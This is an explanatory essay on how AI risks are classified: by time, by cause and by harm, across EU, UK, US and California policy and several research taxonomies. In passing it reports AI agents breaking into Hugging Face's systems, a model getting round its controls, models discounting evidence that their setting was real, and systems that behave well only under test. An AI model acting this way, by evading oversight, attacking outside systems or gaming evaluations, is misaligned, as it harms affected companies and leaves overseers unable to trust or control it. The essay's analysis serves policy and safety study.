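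The list became narrower when experts turned it into instructions. The guidance, called the Code of Practice, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. In the second draft, according to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, companies had to treat "large-scale illegal discrimination" as a systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, names the four risks that companies must always assess under the final version of July 2025:

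- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Companies also have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. These could still include discrimination, but each company must now decide for itself whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk. MediaLaws had already objected that the draft left providers too much room for subjective judgement.

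The legal definition is one likely reason for the change. A systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and weak models also produce discriminatory results. Although discrimination is not on the list, the Act still regulates biased hiring and sentencing software under separate rules for "high-risk" uses. The four named risks are mostly ones that safety researchers worry about, while ethics researchers study most of the high-risk uses. The Act has no near-term or long-term chapter, but its two sets of rules roughly match the interests of the two camps.

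The Code also brings back timing, in a more useful form. A company that signs it divides each risk into tiers of seriousness and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and it has to explain its assumptions. For example, a company that expected to have a model within 18 months that could plan a major cyberattack would have to say so and describe the protections it would need by then. Unlike a general statement that loss of control is a long-term problem, this forecast concerns one ability at one company and leads to a specific duty, so the company can revise it without moving the risk from one class to another.

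### "Current and emerging"

Officials often pair "current" or "existing" risks with "emerging" ones. "Current and emerging risks" is a common bureaucratic phrase that governments also use for diseases and cyber threats, and it does not seem to have a single origin in AI policy. Its variants have meant quite different things.

In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a framework for managing AI risk. It described risks as long-term or short-term, high or low in probability, systemic or localised, and high or low in impact. This is close to Prunkl and Whittlestone's proposal to treat the dimensions separately. In a 2024 supplement on generative AI, NIST used time to describe how quickly harm unfolds. A fake explicit image can cause distress at once, while disinformation may wear down trust in institutions over many years.

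Under the G7's code of conduct, companies should watch for "emerging risks," among other things, after they release a system. These are problems that come to light through use, and they may have nothing to do with advanced abilities. In May 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI incident as an event in which AI leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A hazard can be happening today, such as a self-driving car running a red light without hitting anyone. That same month, the Seoul ministers paired "current," a word for time, with "frontier," a word for capability.

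The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, is probably the most influential use of "emerging". Governments wanted a shared account of the science, somewhat like the reports that climate negotiators rely on, and asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The leaders in Seoul intended to use such assessments to "guide and align" their policies. The report's mandate is to summarise evidence about general-purpose AI without recommending particular policies, so governments that disagree about regulation can support it more easily.

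The first full edition (January 2025) covered a broad range of harms. The February 2026 edition concentrates on emerging risks, which it defines as those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. Some already cause documented harm, while others remain uncertain but could be severe. This definition of "emerging" is based on capability rather than time, so using an AI-generated voice to trick someone into sending money counts as an emerging risk, even though criminals have done this for years.

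The definition works well for a report that has to keep up with new models, but it also affects what readers find. The 2025 edition had a section on bias, and the 2026 edition does not. An official who relied only on the newer edition could easily conclude that bias was no longer a problem, when only the report's scope had changed.

### From safety to security

Three days after the French summit ended, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

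"Security" usually implies an adversary, so the new name sorts risks mainly by cause. It does not separate near-term from long-term risks, since it covers both fraud, which was already common, and AI-designed weapons, which were largely a fear about the future. The announcement was unusually explicit about priorities. Earlier texts had mentioned bias in an opening paragraph and not returned to it, while this one stated that the institute would leave it to others. Loss of control fits the name less well, because it may not involve an adversary, but the institute continued to study it.

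The American change went further, to a name with neither "safety" nor "security" in it. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute, which Harris had announced in London, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But national security remained central to the centre's work. The department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

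"Demonstrable" refers to evidence, so it excludes risks that officials consider speculative, whether near or far away. Taken literally, it would have ruled out the AI-driven malware that the AAAI panel wanted to study in 2009, before anyone had seen such an attack. The examples suggest that the department did not take the word literally, since nobody had demonstrated a chemical attack that depended on AI. In practice, an official can show that a model has a dangerous ability before anyone uses it. How far that reasoning extends to loss of control depends on whether one accepts laboratory experiments as a demonstration.

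### Fifty people or a billion dollars

In September 2025, a year after vetoing a broader bill on catastrophic risks, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

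The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold.

Any numbers would be arbitrary, but these make the discussion more concrete. Fifty casualties is the scale of a serious train crash, far from extinction, so a legislator could vote for the law without having any opinion about superintelligence. The definition also has no time limit. Like the European one, it depends on whether a risk is foreseeable.

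The law's threshold applies to a single incident, so it can exclude harm that accumulates over time. If an AI system's bad medical advice seriously injured one person a week, after a year it would have injured more people than the threshold, but in 52 separate incidents.

| Case | Bletchley: frontier risk | EU: systemic risk | California: catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased sentencing score | No; a risk of daily life | No; the software is not general-purpose | No |
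| AI help with a biological weapon | Yes | Yes, by name | Yes, if more than 50 people could die or suffer serious injury |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes | Probably, as cyber offence or loss of control | Not at that scale; a far more damaging one would count |
| Slow loss of trust in the news | Partly, through disinformation | Possibly, as harmful manipulation | No; there is no single incident |

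None of the three columns depends on when the harm will occur, yet all three exclude the sentencing score, the standard near-term example. They barely cover the slow loss of trust either. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario of gradual collapse, many such harms weaken society until it cannot recover from a shock. A law that counts casualties by incident would cover the final shock but miss most of what made it so destructive. This is a reasonable trade-off for a clear rule, as long as other laws deal with gradual harm.

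Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* points out that the term "loss of control" appears in SB 53, in a bill before the US Senate and in the European Code, but that policymakers still lack a shared understanding of what it means. This became a practical problem with the July 2026 break-in, since whether the incident counts as a loss of control depends on which document an official consults.

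### The texts of 2026

The names of the summits changed as well, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris and, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. "Impact" includes both benefits and harms, whenever they occur. The Indian organisers made "safe and trusted AI" one of seven themes, alongside others such as science, skills and wider access to computing power. Governments that worried mainly about being left behind could accept this agenda more easily than one about frontier AI, since few of them had companies developing it. The agenda also gave extreme risks much less prominence than they had at Bletchley.

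The United Nations has taken a similarly broad approach. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI every year, excluding military uses. It scheduled the first meeting of a new global dialogue on AI governance for Geneva in July 2026, where the panel was to present its work. The panel's mandate does not divide risks by time or limit them to the most advanced models, so the panel can study both a biased welfare system and a model that evades control, but it has little guidance on how much space to give each.

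That September, President Trump proposed calling the most advanced AI "super intelligence." This reversed the approach taken at Bletchley, where officials had discussed possible future dangers in terms of existing models.

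## Do classifications by cause replace the old distinction?

While governments were looking for wording that ministers could sign, researchers were building risk taxonomies, which sort risks into classes by a stated principle. A common principle is cause. People can ask who or what would cause a harm without knowing when it will happen, so classes such as "misuse" and "accident" seem to avoid the argument about near-term and long-term risk altogether.

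### The last step before the harm

By 2019 many people divided AI risks into just two classes, misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person uses AI unethically, for instance to automate phishing attacks. In an accident, the AI behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that people who think this way tend to look only at the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed.

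Their example was a fatal crash in early 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Commentators first blamed the car's computer vision. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brakes to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched those brakes off. Better computer vision would therefore probably not have saved the victim. The engineers feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

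Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore called for a "structural perspective", which considers the incentives around a technology. Incentives can make AI more dangerous, as they did at Uber, and AI can also change incentives. For example, governments deter nuclear attacks partly by being able to strike back after one. If AI made it easier to find submarines and missiles, a government that feared losing its own might strike first in a crisis. Nobody would have misused AI, no AI would have failed, and the fighting might not involve AI at all. In such cases, changing one person's behaviour would barely reduce the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

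They acknowledged that the nuclear scenario might not be plausible. But sorting by cause had an advantage over sorting by time, because it let them discuss that scenario alongside the loss of jobs and privacy, which most people called near-term issues. All three could come about without an accident or any obvious misuse.

"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" presents the structural perspective as a way of looking at any risk, including one that first seems to be an accident. Later writers mostly turned it into a third class, alongside accidents and misuse. That loses part of the point, because anyone putting the Uber crash in a single class must choose between the faulty decision and the pressure behind it.

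### From chatbots to catastrophes

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sorted 21 risks into six areas in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). The areas were discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, malicious uses, harms from conversation with humanlike chatbots, and wider harms to jobs, fair access and the environment.

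For each area, they described the mechanism and the types of harm. Discrimination, for instance, arises because a model accurately reflects the language in its training data, including its prejudices. A model can therefore do what its engineers trained it to do and still discriminate, and this harm fits neither misuse nor accident very well. They wanted to know the mechanism because it may suggest a remedy. If a model reveals someone's address because the address was in its training data, developers can remove such details before training the next model.

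This classification is only partly by cause. "Malicious uses" describes what someone intended, while "misinformation" describes a kind of harm, whoever causes it. A fake news campaign could go under either heading.

Two taxonomies from June 2023 classified much larger disasters. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) sorted them into four groups by source. All three worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction a few weeks earlier.

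- *Malicious use* is intentional. In 2022 researchers took an AI system that designed drugs and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons.
- An *AI race* is a cause in the environment. Companies or armies deploy unsafe AI because they fear that their rivals will.
- *Organizational risks* are accidental, such as a laboratory with poor security letting a dangerous model leak.
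- *Rogue AIs* are an internal cause, because the problem lies in the system's own goals. A system might behave well only during tests, much as Volkswagen's cars produced low emissions only in the laboratory.

They then showed how the sources combine. A race might lead a company to spend less on security, so that a model leaks and a terrorist uses it. They also rejected a sharp line between present and future, calling ongoing harms, catastrophic risks and existential risks "deeply intertwined". They argued that disinformation and concentrated power were already doing damage, and that AI could make them bad enough to cause a catastrophe from which humanity might not recover. Atoosa Kasirzadeh developed a similar idea the following year.

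The taxonomy by Hendrycks and colleagues has no rule for deciding which cause counts when several are present. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, supplied one. They borrowed the idea of a fault tree from safety engineers, who use it to check that they have considered every way a system could fail. Given some harm from AI on the scale of a whole society, the user asks these questions in order and stops at the first "no":

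1. Is one group, such as a company, mainly accountable for creating the technology? If not, the class is *diffusion of responsibility*.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major effect on society? If not, the effect was *bigger than expected*.
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? If not, it was *worse than expected*.
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, they showed *willful indifference*.
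5. Were they acting mainly for a government? If not, the class is *criminal weaponization*, and if so, *state weaponization*.

Critch and Russell's scheme has a category for every case, but they admitted that this alone doesn't make a scheme useful. Sorting disasters by whether the day of the month was a prime number would also cover every case. They chose to classify by accountability because it suggests where to look for new risks and which policies might help.

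They illustrated diffusion of responsibility with two stories. In one, scientists release a free tool that answers questions about people from public information. Employers ask it whether applicants are likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, some begin to steal, and the police, who use the same tool, arrest more of them. The tool then learns from the arrests. In the other story, companies automate their management, then everything else, and begin to trade mainly with one another. People benefit at first but gradually lose the ability to understand or stop this "production web", which eventually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen they need.

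The old labels would make an unfair hiring tool a near-term risk and the end of humanity a long-term one. Critch and Russell put them in one class because in both, people lose power through the combined actions of many organisations, none of which is in charge. Their stories show that this route to harm is conceivable, but not that it is likely. The closest real case they gave is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage.

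### Who has bad intent?

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, has perhaps the simplest scheme, dividing risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across society, and the 2026 edition discusses two of them, the effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. EU law uses "systemic" for large-scale harm from the most capable models, so it classifies help with a biological weapon as a systemic risk, while the report classifies it as malicious use.

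Carina Prunkl, who criticized the near-term and long-term labels in 2020, was one of the two lead writers of the 2026 edition. None of the edition's three classes refers to time.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) grouped risks by what it would take to prevent them. In *misuse*, the user deliberately causes harm. In *misalignment*, the AI knowingly does something its developer did not intend, such as giving a convincing answer it knows is wrong. In a *mistake*, the AI does not know that it is causing harm. In the paper's example, an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. *Structural risks* arise among many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault.

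Misuse and misalignment are separated because they require different defenses. To stop a malicious user, a company can restrict who has access to its model and protect the model from theft. To guard against a misaligned model, the company has to treat the model as an untrusted insider, monitoring what it does and limiting what it can reach. Ordinary testing should prevent most mistakes.

Shah and colleagues wrote that their four areas are "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and leave gaps. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it escape. The line between misalignment and mistakes also depends on what an AI "knows", which is hard to establish. Shah and colleagues use "knows" very broadly, to include a bias the model has learned as a kind of instinct.

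### A list of lists

By 2024 there were so many of these schemes that a group led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began to collect them. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) complained that people used one word for different risks and different words for the same risk. "Privacy", for example, might refer to a chatbot leaking personal data or to government surveillance.

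The MIT AI Risk Repository's researchers searched databases of published papers and preprints, followed up citations and asked experts, and found 17,288 documents. Software that learned from their decisions helped them find the relevant ones, and they stopped after screening 7,945, when more screening seemed unlikely to help. They read 91 in full and kept 43. Later recommendations added 31 more. The repository's *Repository Update* of December 2025 alone added nine frameworks and about 200 categories of risk. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

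Slattery and colleagues sorted these risks both by cause and by kind of harm. About 86% of the entries had enough detail to sort by cause.

| Question about the cause | Results |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes the harm? | AI 42%; people 38%; both together or unclear 21% |
| Is it intentional? | Yes 35%; no 35%; unclear for the rest |
| When does it occur? | After deployment 62%; before deployment 13%; both or unclear 25% |

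"When" here refers to whether the AI system is in use yet, not to the calendar. A sentencing score from 2013 and a machine takeover in 2060 would both come after deployment, while an attack on a company this year by a model its developer was still testing could come before it. The column therefore doesn't separate near-term from long-term risks, but it is useful because, as Slattery and colleagues warned, too much attention to AI in use could hide dangers that arise during development.

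The percentages describe what writers have listed, not how much harm AI does. A risk that appears in 40 frameworks adds 40 entries, and the repository does not record how likely or severe any risk is. Outsiders have also not tested whether they would sort the risks the same way.

Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks by kind of harm into 24 narrow categories, and the average framework covered only eight of them. Just 7% of frameworks covered risks from many AI systems interacting, yet hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack only months later.

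The 24 categories belong to seven broad domains. Six closely match the six areas that Weidinger and colleagues had used for language models. The seventh, on the safety and failures of AI systems, includes AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes. Weidinger and colleagues had left out dangers that depended on abilities several years away. The newer classification includes such dangers within one of its domains instead of separating them by when they might occur.

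Researchers have begun to use these categories to check which risks governments cover. The MIT AI Risk Repository worked with CSET, the Georgetown research centre, to map more than 1,000 governance documents to several taxonomies, including one of risks (*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

### Four cases under three schemes

If causes were easier to agree on than dates, different schemes should put the same case in similar classes. As a test, the table classifies four cases under different schemes. The placements are judgements, and some cases are barely within a scheme's scope.

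| Case | Critch and Russell | Bengio and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased sentencing score | Bigger than expected, worse than expected or willful indifference | Closest to a malfunction, but outside the 2026 edition's scope | Closest to a mistake, but not severe enough to be covered |
| AI-assisted fraud | Criminal weaponization if criminals built the AI; otherwise often worse than expected or willful indifference | Malicious use | Misuse, but usually not severe enough |
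| Agents breaking into an outside company's systems | Bigger than expected, worse than expected or willful indifference | Malfunction, although cyberattacks come under malicious use | Misalignment or a mistake |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Diffusion of responsibility | Systemic risk | Structural risk, which they set aside |

The sentencing score is hard to classify by cause because its category depends on what its makers expected, though the defendant's sentence is the same in every case. The creator of COMPAS testified that he had not designed it for sentencing, which suggests an effect bigger than expected. If the company knew that courts would use it but believed it was fair, the result was worse than expected. If the company knew about the uneven errors and sold it anyway, that would be willful indifference.

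Fraud looks simpler, and two of the schemes agree that it is misuse. Critch and Russell disagree because they classify harm by what the AI's creators intended rather than what its user did. If a thief uses an ordinary commercial model to imitate a relative's voice, Critch and Russell would ask whether the company foresaw this and released the model anyway. The difference matters for policy because someone who calls the case misuse will probably think first of catching thieves, while someone who calls it willful indifference will think of holding the company liable.

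The agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the hardest case to classify by cause. Bengio and colleagues discuss cyberattacks under malicious use, but nobody involved seems to have wanted to harm the company. The break-in was therefore closer to a malfunction, though probably not to loss of control as they define it. Under Shah and colleagues' scheme, it was misalignment if the agents knew that their developer would not want them to attack a real company, and a mistake if they thought the company was part of the test.

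Real incidents fall on both sides of that line, and some belong on both. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) separates OpenAI's case, in which a model got round its controls, from several at Anthropic, where badly configured tests gave models access to outside systems. The Anthropic cases sound more like mistakes, but in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged its models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Zwetsloot and Dafoe might have asked why OpenAI had switched off safeguards before its test, as Uber's engineers had switched off the brakes. Calling an incident "misalignment" or a "mistake" doesn't explain that decision.

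Under all three schemes, a gradual loss of human influence has no single culprit, though even this agreement is partly a matter of wording. Bengio and colleagues mostly discuss individuals, such as people who think less critically because they rely on AI, while Critch and Russell imagine humanity losing control of its economy. The schemes also lead to different priorities. Critch and Russell put this class of risk first. Shah and colleagues left structural risks out of their paper because a single developer can do little about them and they often require new norms or institutions.

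### How time comes back

None of the classes in the table is named after a time period, but timing still tends to influence which risks people include when they make a taxonomy.

Weidinger and colleagues marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated" and explicitly excluded those that depended on abilities several years in the future. They did not use the old label "long-term" for any of their classes, but they still used it in their statement of scope, where they referred readers interested in "such long-term risks" to other work.

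Shah and colleagues used a threshold of severity instead, covering only incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity". This has a similar effect to a cutoff date, because it selects mostly for harms that have not happened yet. They explained that people cannot wait to observe harm on this scale before deciding how to prevent it. The evidence therefore has to come from tests and forecasts. The threshold excludes a biased sentencing score, which others had set aside as near-term, because the harm is not severe enough. Shah and colleagues did say that less severe risks were important too.

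They also relied on a timeline. They thought it plausible that by 2030 someone would build AI that matched the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. So they concentrated on precautions that developers could quickly add to existing methods, and left out basic research that might take many years. They also left any new dangers from superintelligence for later. They used the forecast to help decide which solutions to discuss, but not to define any of the four areas.

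Unlike Weidinger and colleagues, Bengio and colleagues concentrated on the risks that scientists understood least, and the 2026 edition of their report dropped privacy, copyright and environmental damage along with bias. They justified this by what they call the "evidence dilemma", in which officials who act too early may commit themselves to measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. This argument is reasonable for a report that other bodies are meant to complement. But as a result, their taxonomy left out some risks partly because the evidence on them was less uncertain, whereas Weidinger and colleagues left out risks for being too speculative.

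The order of topics within chapters is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Bengio and colleagues' chapter on malicious use begins with scams and fake intimate images, which are well documented, and ends with biological and chemical weapons. Their discussion of malfunctions begins with unreliable answers and ends with loss of control. Both move roughly from present harms to possible ones. The chapter on systemic risks does not, so the order may only be a convenient way to arrange the material.

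The World Internet Conference's report follows this pattern explicitly. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who had tried to bridge near-term and long-term concerns in 2019, co-led the programme that produced it. The report sorts risks by impact into five classes and rates the evidence and severity of each. The first three are crime, damage to public information, and failures in critical systems such as hospitals and finance, all of which the report describes as already doing considerable harm. Effects on work, education and judgement come fourth because they build up slowly. "Catastrophic and existential risks" come last, with limited real-world exposure so far. This last class includes the recent break-ins by AI agents, although they did little damage, evidently because what they might lead to counted for more.

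The report then sets priorities by potential consequences and by urgency, which depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. A fast-spreading scam needs quick containment, a slow change in employment needs years of monitoring, and a model that could cause irreversible damage needs testing before release, even if the damage has never happened. Asking how much time is left to act is more useful than asking whether a risk is near or far, because a distant danger may require early work. But the report sets no numerical thresholds for urgency, so officials could still disagree about nearly every case.

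Classifying risks by cause cannot replace classifying them by time, because the same cause can operate at any time. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* points out that people might prevent a catastrophic misuse of AGI for a while, but it could still happen later, after the technology, the institutions or the people in charge have changed. The category "malicious use" already includes both scams happening today and a plague that nobody has made yet. Knowing that both are malicious helps a government choose the kind of precaution, such as restricting access to a model, but doesn't help it decide which of them to work on this year.

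### Missing culprits and missing victims

A classification by cause can also obscure who is responsible. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* took its author to mean that much of the danger might come from negligence, which fits neither category. A company that skips a safety test does not intend a disaster, but "accident" makes the result sound like bad luck. Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper, replied that people do blame companies for accidents with their products, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. He thought "structural" was more likely to suggest that nobody had done anything wrong.

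Both concerns seem justified, and a scheme can address them if it includes responsibility as an explicit criterion. Critch and Russell's "willful indifference" category covers a company that knows its product is harmful and keeps selling it. However, the questions in their decision tree are all about the creators, so the classification doesn't depend on who gets hurt.

A more serious objection to sorting by cause is that it leaves out how severe a harm is and who suffers it. A wrong sentencing score and a chatbot's bad recipe could both be classified as malfunctions, though the score may lead to a person spending years in prison. If the error falls mainly on black defendants, the classification leaves that out too, and people who study discrimination would call it the most important fact about the case.

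Fixing a problem can also require knowing whom it harms. Weidinger and colleagues describe Amazon's attempt to build software that ranked job applicants. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Its developers corrected that, but the software still discriminated in other ways because it had learned from the company's past hiring. They knew the cause but could not remove it, and they could tell that the repair had failed only by checking what happened to women. Prejudices also differ from place to place. Caste, for example, matters in India but hardly at all in many other countries. The people best able to recognise a harmful stereotype are often those it affects.

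Defenders of causal schemes can reply that each list has a purpose. A list organised by victim might group fraud, biased software and pollution because they all hurt the same neighbourhood, but an engineer would not learn from it what to repair. Shah and colleagues grouped risks by the precautions they need, so it makes sense to ask who has bad intent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe could add that looking at structure brings in people who study victims. They wanted historians and social scientists to work on AI because these researchers know how outcomes like segregation can arise without anyone necessarily intending them.

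The best reply is to classify risks by both cause and harm. Weidinger and colleagues listed the types of harm beside each mechanism, and Slattery and colleagues sorted the same risks once by cause and once by harm. The first of their seven domains is discrimination, which includes AI that works less well for some groups than for others. A user can look up both the cause of a problem and the kind of harm it did.

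Even this repository describes kinds of harm more than the people who suffer them. Slattery and colleagues left out documents not written in English because they lacked the resources to find and translate them. To keep the repository broad, they also left out documents that dealt with only one place or one sector, which are the most likely to describe particular victims. A reader who wanted to know how sentencing software had affected defendants in Broward County would still need the court records.
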